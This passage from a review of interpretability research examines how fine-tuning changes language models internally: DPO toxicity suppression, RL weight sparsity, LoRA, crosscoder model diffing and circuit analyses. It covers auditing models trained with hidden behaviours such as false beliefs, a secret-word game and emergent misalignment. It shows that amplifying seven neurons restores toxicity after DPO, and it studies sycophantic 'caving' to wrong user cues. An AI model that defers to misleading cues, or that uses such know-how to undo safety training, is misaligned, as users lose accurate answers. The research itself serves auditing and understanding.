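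They tested this by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, so that they would respond more strongly again. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. This is good evidence that DPO left the means of producing toxic text in place. It is much weaker evidence about how DPO suppressed toxicity, because amplifying seven neurons tenfold could overwhelm a suppression that worked mainly through other components.

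### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) ran the missing test in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Andrew Lee is an author of both papers.) In the pre-DPO model, they used activation patching to set the toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO, and changed nothing else. If DPO works mainly by reducing those neurons' activations, the patched model should be about as harmless as the fine-tuned one.

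It wasn't, in any of the four models they tried. The table gives average toxicity scores from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

| Model | Before DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
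| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

In GPT-2 medium, the toxic neurons account for 24% of the drop that DPO produces. In the other models, they account for 2.5% to 16.5%.

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much every MLP neuron writes along the probe's toxic direction. For a neuron with activation m and value vector v, this is m times the component of v in that direction. DPO lowered this amount for 52% to 58% of neurons and raised it for nearly all the others, and the two effects mostly cancelled within each layer. The net reduction can still be large because there are so many neurons. If 256 neurons each write 0.005 less toxicity, the total falls by 1.3, but if 100,000 neurons each write 0.0001 less, it falls by 10.

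The neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO fall into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. DPO therefore also reduced toxicity by raising the activations of neurons that point away from it, which a search for toxic neurons would miss. Patching all four groups took toxicity below the DPO level in two models and achieved 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction in the other two.

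This second patching test is partly circular. Yang and colleagues chose the neurons that had moved in the helpful direction and left out those that had moved the other way, so it isn't surprising that the patched models sometimes overshot. They also ran a better check, an edit that uses no information from the fine-tuned model. They took the 55% of neurons in each group that were most closely aligned with the probe, for or against, and changed their activations by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. Toxicity matched the DPO level in Llama and fell below it in the other three models. This shows that tiny shifts spread over many neurons are enough to produce an effect of this size, though the edit isn't a replica of DPO, because it did more damage to how well the models continued ordinary Wikipedia sentences.

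Much of the original account survives. The MLP value vectors barely moved in any of the four models, the toxic ones were still present, and the effect came from many small contributions, as Lee and colleagues had said of the shift in the residual stream. But the claim that this shift works mainly by suppressing the toxic neurons fails. Training still seems to have changed how the models use existing components, since neither paper found a new step. However, no single component controls the effect, and it is unlike the compact wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in models that count letters. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from DPO's comparison with a frozen copy of the model, which discourages drastic local changes.

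Even the four groups depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2 medium, most value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, and the researchers could no longer sort the neurons consistently.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Another approach is to count the weights that training changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, which they define to include DPO. They treated a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, depending on the model. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

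The weights that RL changed were spread throughout the model rather than concentrated in one part. Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of them, and the changes to each matrix had on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Unlike a low-rank adapter, these changes can therefore respond to almost any direction in a layer's input.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sparse updates come mainly from training on text that the model already finds likely, rather than from using RL instead of SFT. SFT on answers that the model itself had generated left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only 7.7% unchanged in one model.

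Rounding is a less interesting explanation. These models store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears when the weight is stored. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. If each training step moves the weight by 0.000003, it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. Training software often keeps a more precise copy in which these steps accumulate, but the published checkpoint doesn't show them. The same paper cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

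It also finds that sparsity depends mainly on the learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues could not always find out how the public checkpoints had been trained, so some of the difference they saw between RL and SFT may be due to lower learning rates in RL.

Rounding may be only part of the explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that low precision amplifies a real bias in where RL makes its larger changes. It found that the updated weights overlapped less than they would by chance with the "principal" weights, those most closely tied to a matrix's dominant directions. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) accepts this account, in which small steps, the structure of the pretrained weights and rounding all contribute.

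The choice of threshold matters at least as much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By that measure, no weights changed in two RL runs, one with full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model and one with LoRA on a 32-billion-parameter model. So the share of weights that RL changes may be zero, a fifth or nearly all of them, depending on the precision and the threshold. A mechanism can't be identified from any of these figures.

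Mukherjee and colleagues have two further results that seem to point to a special subnetwork. In one, about 60% of the changed weights overlapped between two runs with different random seeds, compared with 37% expected by chance. But rounding hides changes to large weights more readily than changes to small ones, and this alone would make different runs appear to change the same weights. The runs may also have changed those weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the directions of the updates in pairs of RL models and concluded that, unlike those of SFT models, they do not converge on shared directions.

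In the other experiment, they repeated the training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The new model performed slightly better than the model from the first run and had the same value for 94% of its weights after DPO, and for 90.5% after an RL method called PRIME. The match is striking, but the frozen weights would have ended up where they started anyway. The experiment shows that training did not need to update the other weights, but it does not show that the changed weights form a working unit.

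### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Two models can also reach the same accuracy through different changes to their weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) studied this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of terms. Each term takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and writes the result along one direction in the output. The terms with the largest singular values have the largest effect on the matrix's output.

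Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the dominant output directions after fine-tuning with all the directions in the original matrix. Nearly every dominant direction had a close counterpart in the original after full fine-tuning, but LoRA produced some that had none, which they call "intruder dimensions". The intruder dimensions appeared in LLaMA2-7B with adapters of rank up to at least 256, and in RoBERTa, a smaller model, after fine-tuning on six classification tasks. They disappeared when the adapter was large enough to resemble a full update, at rank 2,048 on a mathematics dataset.

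Fine-tuning can add new directions with large singular values, called intruder dimensions, to a model's weight matrices. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether these directions account for the new skill. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, they shrank the largest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. Accuracy on the task fell by 0.1%, while forgetting, measured as the rise in the model's error on pretraining text, fell by a third. As a control, they shrank original directions with similar singular values, and forgetting got worse.

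The most conspicuous change in the weights therefore contributed little to the task and did considerable harm elsewhere. The test doesn't show that intruder dimensions are useless, because keeping 30% of one may still be enough for the task. They also aren't the only cause of forgetting, since full fine-tuning on a single task generally made the models forget more than LoRA did, without producing any intruder dimensions.

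The comparison also shows that models with the same accuracy on one task can differ in other ways. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained LoRA models with two settings of a scaling factor and got equivalent accuracy on the target task, but one setting produced more intruder dimensions and considerably more forgetting. When they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

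### One dictionary for two models

Comparing the activations of both checkpoints on the same texts can show which texts a change in weights affects. The difference in weights can't show this by itself, because it is the same for every text.

One way to compare a model before and after fine-tuning is to train a sparse autoencoder on the base model and use its features to rebuild the fine-tuned model's activations. If the error hardly rises, the two models share most of their feature directions, and any difference is mainly in when and how strongly the features are active. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical use of a similar idea by Wang and colleagues, who measured sparse-autoencoder features in both a base model and its fine-tuned version, then searched about 1,000 of them for those behind emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, training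 on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. This search depends on the features being meaningful in both models.

Even a dictionary that transfers almost perfectly could miss the part of the activations that produces a new behaviour. Suppose an activation vector has a squared length of 100, and the part that produces the new behaviour has a squared length of 0.1. A dictionary that ignores this part can still account for 99.9% of the squared length. Kassem and colleagues argue that this is normal after narrow fine-tuning, where the features that matter most for the new behaviour contribute little to the reconstruction error.

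A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary from both models at once. For each position in a text, it takes the base model's activation a and the fine-tuned model's activation b, and computes one set of feature strengths z from the two together. Each feature i has two decoder vectors, p_i for the base model and q_i for the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder rebuilds a as the sum of z_i p_i and b as the sum of z_i q_i, and training minimises

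‖a − Σ z_i p_i‖² + ‖b − Σ z_i q_i‖²

while allowing only a few features to be active at a time.

Researchers then label each feature by comparing the lengths of its two decoder vectors:

r_i = ‖q_i‖ / (‖p_i‖ + ‖q_i‖)

If a feature's vectors have lengths 0.9 in the base model and 1.1 in the fine-tuned model, the ratio is 0.55 and the feature counts as shared. If the lengths are 0.1 and 1.9, the ratio is 0.95 and the feature looks specific to the fine-tuned model. If the ratio is near zero, the base model had the feature and fine-tuning has apparently removed it.

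The ratio does not distinguish a new mechanism from a new use of an old one. Both models share the same z, so if fine-tuning makes an existing feature three times as strong on the same texts, q_i will be three times as long as p_i and the ratio will be 0.75. The ratio also ignores direction, so two decoder vectors of equal length get a ratio of 0.5 even if they point in unrelated directions, in which case the feature may not mean the same thing in the two models.

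### False "new" features

Some features get an extreme ratio only because of how the crosscoder was trained. Kassem and colleagues credit Minder and colleagues (2025) with showing that this happens under one common way of keeping the number of active features small, which is to add a penalty to the training objective:

λ Σ z_i (‖p_i‖ + ‖q_i‖)

The first problem is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1, its true contribution is 0.3 in the base model and 1.5 in the fine-tuned model, and λ is 0.6. For a true contribution c, the best decoder length n minimises (c − n)² + 0.6n, which gives n = c − 0.3. The penalty therefore shortens the fine-tuned model's decoder from 1.5 to 1.2 and the base model's from 0.3 to 0. The correct ratio is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83, but the crosscoder gives 1.2/1.2, or 1, so a feature that the base model used weakly appears to be absent from it.

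The second problem is decoupling, where the crosscoder splits one concept into two features. If both models represent a concept equally well, a single shared feature with a decoder length of 1 for each model has a penalty of 2λ. A pair of features, one with lengths of 1 and 0 and the other with lengths of 0 and 1, has the same penalty and gives an equally good reconstruction, so training does not favor the shared feature. If the crosscoder learns the pair, fine-tuning appears to have removed one feature and created another.

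As a remedy, Kassem and colleagues adopt BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on decoder length and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text positions. The base model's small contribution of 0.3 can then remain above zero. Because only a limited number of features are kept, and splitting a concept in two would use up two of them, training favors a single shared feature.

BatchTopK doesn't make every extreme ratio trustworthy. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used it to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two models from different developers. Even among the 500 features most specific to Llama, the average ratio was 0.89, which corresponds to a decoder vector in Qwen about an eighth as long as the one in Llama.

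They then tested whether such features had different effects in the two models. They used a separate linear map to translate each feature's direction from one model into the other, steered both models by adding the direction to their activations, and had Claude 4.1 Opus judge how similar the results were. Many of the supposedly exclusive features got the lowest exclusivity score, meaning that steering with them had much the same effect in both models.

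Jiralerspong and Bricken propose reserving some features for each model and forcing their decoders for the other model to zero. In artificial data where they knew the right answer, this version found more of the features that were exclusive to one model, but usually also mislabelled more shared features as exclusive. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing something is worse than a false alarm. The method is less suitable for questions about mechanism, because the researchers set these decoders to zero themselves, so a zero no longer shows that the other model lacks the feature.

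### Internal change and output change

In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell claims that the total amount of internal change and the change in outputs move in opposite directions in large models, although one might expect them to rise and fall together. The work is an unreviewed post based on a forthcoming paper. It covers 12 LoRA runs, one for each combination of four training texts and three sizes of Llama. Blackwell estimated internal change with crosscoders and measured the change in outputs with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

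The claim rests on a rank correlation of −0.80 among the models with 70 billion parameters. There are only four of them.

| Training text | Peak internal change | Output change (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 39.8 | 1.41 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Seneca | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 0.478 |

Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and 8 of those give a correlation at least as far from zero as this one, so a result like this would occur a third of the time if the two quantities were unrelated. The correlation also depends on the first and last rows. Between Marcus Aurelius and Seneca, the text with more internal change also has more output change. Across all 12 runs the correlation is +0.71, although Blackwell reasonably objects that larger models score higher on both measures.

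The model trained on advertising copy had by far the largest internal change and the smallest change in outputs, while the one trained on instructions had the reverse. Blackwell attributes this to the first model building new features and the second mostly reweighting old ones. But by a second measure, which compares activations without a crosscoder, the instruction model changed the most in the late layers, so "internal change" evidently isn't a single quantity.

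### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

A difference in activations may be informative even if its size isn't. In another paper, Minder and colleagues (2025) reported that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in activation differences. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses tools that turn activations into words. One of these, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the network to see which tokens score highest. An AI agent reads the results, guesses what the model was fine-tuned on and questions the model to refine its guess.

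Delta-Crosscoder looks for the same traces with a dictionary of features. An ordinary crosscoder has little incentive to represent a small difference between the models, so Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ and add a term to the objective:

‖(b − a) − Σ z_i (q_i − p_i)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features, which have to predict the difference between the two activations directly. For part of the training data, each model wrote replies to a set of prompts, and both models were then run on every reply. Both models therefore process identical text, as required, including text on which they are likely to disagree.

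Kassem and colleagues tried the method on ten models that researchers had trained to have an odd behaviour. Some had been trained to treat a false fact as true, and one to play a game in which it hinted at a secret word without saying it. For each model, Kassem's team used steering to test the three reserved features with the most extreme ratios. In all ten models, at least one of these features affected the trained behaviour. An earlier crosscoder variant yielded such a feature in six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in about four.

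To check that the method doesn't find differences where none exist, they also applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the ratios stayed within 0.01 of 0.5. This result is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding, since identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare two models after different but equally harmless fine-tuning.

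The traces can reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two steered replies and the five passages that most strongly activated a feature, and asked it to guess what the fine-tuning was for. It scored 5 out of 5 on the secret-word game, as did the Activation Difference Lens. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and emergent misalignment, but the lens did better on a preference for cats that a model had learned from sequences of numbers. Questioning the model was an advantage only the lens method had.

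Identifying the topic of the training data doesn't reveal the mechanism, though. One fine-tuned model had learned false claims about baking, including that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. Adding its strongest feature made the model mention ovens and cooling in reply to unrelated questions. This shows that the feature represents the subject of cakes, but it doesn't on its own show how the model came to accept the false claim.

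In a further test, Kassem and colleagues added the same feature to the base model's activations. The base model had correctly disagreed with the claim about the oven, but with the feature added, it agreed. Its later layers could therefore already turn this direction into the false answer. A feature that the crosscoder labels as specific to the fine-tuned model may be one that the base model can use but doesn't normally activate. In that case, the feature's appearance after fine-tuning reflects a change in when the model uses an ability it already had.

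Kassem and colleagues report that their method produces no false positives, but they count a false positive only when a method finds no useful feature in a model, which most people would call a miss. In most of the models, steering with the top-ranked feature affected the behaviour, but steering with the other two had no systematic effect, even though they were also among the most distinctive differences between the checkpoints.

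Even a feature that passes the steering test may not fully explain the behaviour. In the models with emergent misalignment, adding the main feature to the base model strongly induced misaligned answers, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model suppressed them less strongly. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the feature mainly amplifies harmful responses, so removing it has a weaker effect. Alternatively, fine-tuning may also have produced the behaviour through other internal changes, just as it reduced toxicity mostly through neurons other than the seven that could restore it.

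## Causal tests on circuits before and after training

If researchers know which components produce a behaviour in a base model, they can test whether the same components still produce it after fine-tuning. They have to intervene on those components in both checkpoints, because an attention head may no longer affect the answer even if its weights have barely changed, or may still perform the same function even if its activations look different.

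### A circuit that keeps track of objects

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues compared the base model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Each test text places seven objects in seven boxes labelled with random letters, for example "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The next word should be "apple".

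Llama gets 66% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. Vicuna, which was trained on conversations shared by users, gets 67%. Goat gets 82%, although it was fine-tuned only on arithmetic. FLoat, which was trained on the same arithmetic without a low-rank adapter, also gets 82%.

Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible. This form of activation patching changes the signal from one component to another without changing the first component's other effects. For each text, they wrote a noise text with different objects and labels and a different question. They replaced the signal along one path with the signal from the noise text and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct object. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, would give a score of −0.25. They started with the heads that act directly on the output and worked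 backwards until they had 90 heads. They then dropped the heads that added less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy, which left 72.

These heads form a chain. Five "structure readers" act at the first mention of Box F and seem to collect information about that stretch of text, although patching did not confirm their function. Twenty "position detectors" act at the second mention, in the question, and find the right object's position in the list. Seven "position transmitters" carry this position to the end of the text, where 40 "value fetchers" use it to attend to "apple" and copy that word to the output.

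Patching supports the surprising claim that the middle of the chain carries a location, not the name of a box or an object. The researchers asked the model about an object in a second list, say the third, and copied the position heads' outputs from that run into the run on the original list. This pushed the model towards the third object of the original list, which was neither the right answer to the original question nor mentioned in the second list.

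### How much of the improvement the old circuit explains

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters" how the model works. Their main evidence comes from running each model after replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, leaving all the MLPs in place. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of each whole model and of three circuits inside it.

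| Model | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads | FLoat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66 | 66 | 77 | 69 |
| Vicuna | 67 | 65 | 76 | 70 |
| Goat | 82 | 73 | 81 | 76 |
| FLoat | 82 | 72 | 79 | 82 |

Llama's circuit did far better in every model than random sets of 72 heads, which got almost nothing right. Prakash and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness, which is its accuracy divided by the whole model's. It was 0.97 in Vicuna, 0.89 in Goat and 0.88 in FLoat.

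These figures are high partly because Llama could already do most of the task. If its circuit had not improved, it would still have got 66% right, which is 0.80 of Goat's accuracy. A better measure is the share of the gain that remains when only the old heads are intact. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy by 16 points, of which 7 remain in Goat and 6 in FLoat, less than half in both cases. Even that remaining gain may not come entirely from the heads, because the fine-tuned MLPs were still active. Vicuna had improved by only one point, which is too little for this comparison.

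When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found 175 heads in each and took this as a sign that fine-tuning inserts additional components. But they allowed 200 candidates in these searches and only 90 in Llama, so Llama's circuit could not have been nearly as large. Each new circuit also lacks 18 of the 72 head positions in Llama's, so describing the new circuits as "approximately a superset" of Llama's overstates the overlap.

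In the table, Llama scores 77% with only Goat's heads, 11 points more than with all its heads, though none of its weights have changed. The extra heads must therefore have been useful for the task before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the base model also contains heads that work against the right object, so averaging them out helps. If so, Goat may have improved partly by weakening that opposition, which would be a change of use. The gain with FLoat's heads is only 3 points, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

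The evidence that the mechanism stayed the same comes more from what the heads do than from how many there are. In both fine-tuned circuits, the groups of heads act at the same places in the text, in similar layers, and pass information in the same order. The researchers found more heads in each role but no new roles. Patching also identified the same roles for the value fetchers and position heads.

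### Moving activations from one model to another

Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran Goat and Llama on the same text and replaced the outputs of some of Llama's heads with those of the same heads in Goat. Replacing the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level, and replacing the position transmitters' outputs improved it substantially. Activations from FLoat had similar effects.

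Llama's remaining layers could evidently use the fine-tuned activations without modification. That would be unlikely if training had changed how the heads encode an object, so it is good evidence that the two models still share an internal format.

The patching result is weaker evidence that the value fetchers improved. Their outputs also reflect any earlier improvements, because they come last in the chain. The patch also covered the value fetchers in Goat's larger circuit, not just those it shares with Llama's. Patching only the shared heads would have shown how much of the gain comes from old components, but Prakash and colleagues don't report that test.

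### Arithmetic that the base model could not do

Llama could already do the box task two times out of three, so strengthening its existing mechanism may have been enough. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that such results may not carry over to tasks where the base model does badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on several kinds of arithmetic. Before training, it solved 46.9% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 100, 18.8% of least common multiple problems and 15.7% of number sequences. After fine-tuning with a rank-32 adapter, it solved 97.4%, 92.8% and 92.7%, respectively.

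Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit at successive checkpoints by estimating each connection's effect instead of patching it. They ran the model on a problem and on an altered version of it, which gave two activations for every connection. To score a connection, they multiplied the difference between its two activations by the gradient, which is how steeply the error changes with the activation. They kept the 5% of connections with the highest scores.

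In three tasks, connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. The components were largely the same after training, and most changes in connections were in the middle layers. Connections also changed more than components under full fine-tuning, with two other adapter methods and in two larger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates new circuits by reorganising connections, and they contrast this with the work of Prakash and colleagues.

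The comparison between connections and components is less informative than it seems, because almost any retraining would tend to change connections more. Suppose that a circuit has ten components with 20 connections among them, and training replaces eight connections but keeps every component. Forty percent of the connections have changed, but none of the components have. A component, however, cannot enter or leave a circuit without changing at least one connection. The fixed cut-off of 5% adds to the difference, since a connection just above it may drop out after a tiny change in its score.

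A useful baseline would be how much the circuits differ between two searches on the same model. Wang and colleagues tested how stable their circuits are when they alter the problems, but they did not compare the changes from fine-tuning with that variation. They compared the two models' circuits without running either model's circuit inside the other, a test Prakash and colleagues had used.

It is also unclear what the circuit found before fine-tuning computes. On least common multiples, that circuit reproduced the model's outputs well, but more than 80% of those outputs were wrong. A difference between the circuits before and after fine-tuning may mean that the model learned a way to do the calculation, or only that guessing and calculating use different connections.

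Some evidence suggests that the changes in connections matter in practice. Wang and colleagues gave larger adapters to the five layers whose connections had changed most, and the model solved 82.7% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300. When they picked the five layers at random, it solved 77.5%. The changes seem to indicate where larger adapters help more, but not what the new connections compute.

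### Strengthening, damaging and relearning a circuit

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) gives a cleaner view of one circuit in GPT-2 small over a long period of training. It uses a task whose circuit earlier researchers had worked out. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should continue with "Rebecca". "Name mover" heads attend to Rebecca and copy the name to the output, while other heads steer them away from Mark. "Negative name movers" lower the score for Rebecca, and "backup name movers" take over if a researcher disables the main ones.

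Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on this task for up to 100 epochs, or passes over the data. The gap between the logits for the right name and the repeated one grew from about 3.5 before training to 11.6 after three epochs and 26.8 after 100. New heads joined the circuit but contributed only 2.2 of the gap after three epochs and 0.4 after 100. Most of the gain therefore came from the original heads, unlike in the box task. This task is easier, however, because GPT-2 small was already right about 98% of the time, according to Wang and colleagues, so training mostly made it more certain.

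The original name movers became more selective, attending less to Mark, and wrote more strongly to the residual stream. When Chhabra and colleagues copied attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original, the original model's heads also performed better. The negative name movers grew stronger too, even though they work against the right answer. We would not expect that if training simply strengthened whatever helps and weakened whatever doesn't.

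One backup head, the tenth in layer 10, began to act as an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Chhabra and colleagues call this a change in the head's mechanism. But the original model already used the head to copy names when the main heads were disabled, so by the convention adopted for the spider case, this is a change in how the model uses the head.

They also trained the model on damaged data. In one version, a random name replaced the right one at the end of every sentence. After three epochs, the model still gave Mary the highest score for completing "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", at 21.70, but Elizabeth scored 21.40 and Melissa 21.34. Mary was only about 1.35 times as likely as Elizabeth, a name that isn't in the prompt. With further training, this small preference disappeared.

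The large change in behaviour came mainly from the old circuit, where the name mover heads lost their ability to copy the right name. Chhabra and colleagues found no new mechanism that suppressed the copying. This is hard to describe as only a change in how the model used the heads, unless they still copied names in other kinds of text.

When the researchers retrained the damaged model on correct sentences, it recovered its original mechanisms within a few epochs, which they call neuroplasticity. Jain and colleagues saw a similarly quick return when they reversed the fine-tuning of their small models. This speed is consistent with a circuit that was damaged but not erased, but training may instead have rebuilt a similar circuit from weights that were still close to the originals.

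### Why one researcher's "enhanced" is another's "new"

Suppose that the number of heads that fetch an object doubles during fine-tuning. Three researchers could study this same model and disagree about how much its circuit changed. One who describes the circuit by its roles will report no change, one who lists its parts will report that half of them are new, and one who maps its connections will report that most of them are new.

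Much of the apparent disagreement comes from a difference in emphasis. Prakash and colleagues emphasise the roles that components play, so they conclude that the mechanism stayed the same even though they found 175 heads where there had been 72. Wang and colleagues emphasise connections, so they count a rearrangement of old components as a new circuit. If "mechanism" means the steps that produce a behaviour, extra heads in an old role don't make a new mechanism. We don't know whether the changed connections in Pythia do, because nobody has tested their function.

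The tasks also differ. Llama and GPT-2 small started with a working circuit, while Pythia mostly failed at first, so it had more to learn. A circuit's size and shape also depend on the search, which can return different circuits for the same mechanism.

### Heads that respond to a hint

The most extensive test of this kind examined a case related to the spider example. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, which is text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. A cue could be a sentence from the user such as "I think the answer is B", a false record of the model's own earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an earlier example that gives the same question a wrong label. A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue and chooses the cued option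 with it. The chat models in the study caved at rates from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue.

To find the heads behind this, Gupta and colleagues took cases where a model had caved and replaced one head's output at the last token with its output on the version without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many answers this corrected and then patched the best eight together in other cases. The eight heads reversed 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, counting all four cue types. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. (In Llama, a fifth of the test cases had also helped to select the heads.)

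Largely the same heads are involved in these biases, which researchers usually treat as separate. When Gupta and colleagues selected heads without using one cue type, those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches for that type in the two models they tried. The circuit is less compact in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the best eight heads reversed only 44% of the switches and the best sixteen reversed 58%.

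The mechanism doesn't seem to be specific to errors. In Gemma-2-2B, reducing the attention weight on the cue to a tenth of its original value removed 75% of the caving that a wrong cue added, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct cue added.

### Whether fine-tuning built the circuit

If cue-following came from changes that fine-tuning made to these heads, restoring their old weights should make a chat model cave less often. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights into six of the heads in Tulu-3-8B, a chat model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave the cued answer on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and on 81% to 82% afterwards. Gemma-2-2B was tested only on prompts where it had caved, and its rate fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

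This null result would mean little if copying weights never changed the behaviour, so they also copied weights from the fine-tuned Tulu model into the base model. Copying the MLPs in the first two layers raised the base model's rate of cued answers from 21% to 57%, and copying the first 12 layers raised it to 90%. In the earlier experiment, however, the copied heads in Tulu still received their inputs from fine-tuned layers. The null result therefore shows only that the difference between the models doesn't lie in those heads' query and output weights. It could still lie in the inputs to those heads.

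Most comparisons of base and chat models would nevertheless suggest that fine-tuning creates the bias. Gupta and colleagues argue that the prompt format produces this result. A chat template marks who is speaking with special tokens, and many base models can't answer properly in it, so they give few correct answers that the cue could change. In plain text, both kinds of model can answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model followed the cue, counting only questions that both the base and chat versions answered correctly without it.

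| Model | Base, chat format | Fine-tuned, chat format | Base, plain text | Fine-tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 62 | 70 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 37 | 71 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 48 | 75 | 58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46 | 15 | 51 | 19 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 21 | 15 | 25 | 8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19 | 77 | 33 | 43 |

In chat format, fine-tuning seems to raise caving in four of the six models. In plain text, it significantly lowers caving in four and raises it only in OLMo-2. That increase is not statistically significant when the researchers score the text the model generates instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

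### Two hundred ordinary examples

The base models follow cues in plain text but not in chat format, so something must extend the behaviour to chats. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model for 50 steps on 200 generic examples of an assistant answering users, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, the model then gave the cued answer on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for the Tulu model, whose developers had used 939,000 examples at this stage.

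Without a cue, the small models answered 48% to 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the full model, so some of their cued answers may reflect ignorance. Questions that they answered correctly until the cue appeared provide better evidence. Gupta and colleagues patched the eight heads that they had found in Meta's own chat version of Llama, which undid 54% to 73% of these switches. Patching random heads undid at most 3%. With 200 examples of code instead of general conversation, patching the eight heads undid 37% to 58%.

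These heads were causing a behaviour that the training had never targeted. Fifty steps on unrelated examples seem unlikely to have built the same circuit as Meta's much longer training. The simpler explanation is that the circuit was already there and the examples made it active in chats. In that case, the training would have changed when the model uses the circuit, though the switches that patching did not undo may have other causes.

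An experiment without any training supports this reading. Gupta and colleagues gave the base model questions preceded by eight turns of generic dialogue. On prompts where a chat model gives in to the cue, the base model's rate of cued answers rose from 22% to 69%. In a related test, patching six attention heads reversed 53% of the switches that the dialogue had caused. The weights did not change, so at least some of the shift does not require new mechanisms.

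The chat format mattered. On 41 items that the base model answered correctly in either case, it switched to the cued option on 19 after the dialogue and on none after the same text without speaker markers. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the 41 items came from only 11 distinct questions. They also tried dialogues in which the user states a false fact, but the base model then almost never chose either the correct or the cued option, so it remains unclear whether speaker markers alone are enough to cause the switch.

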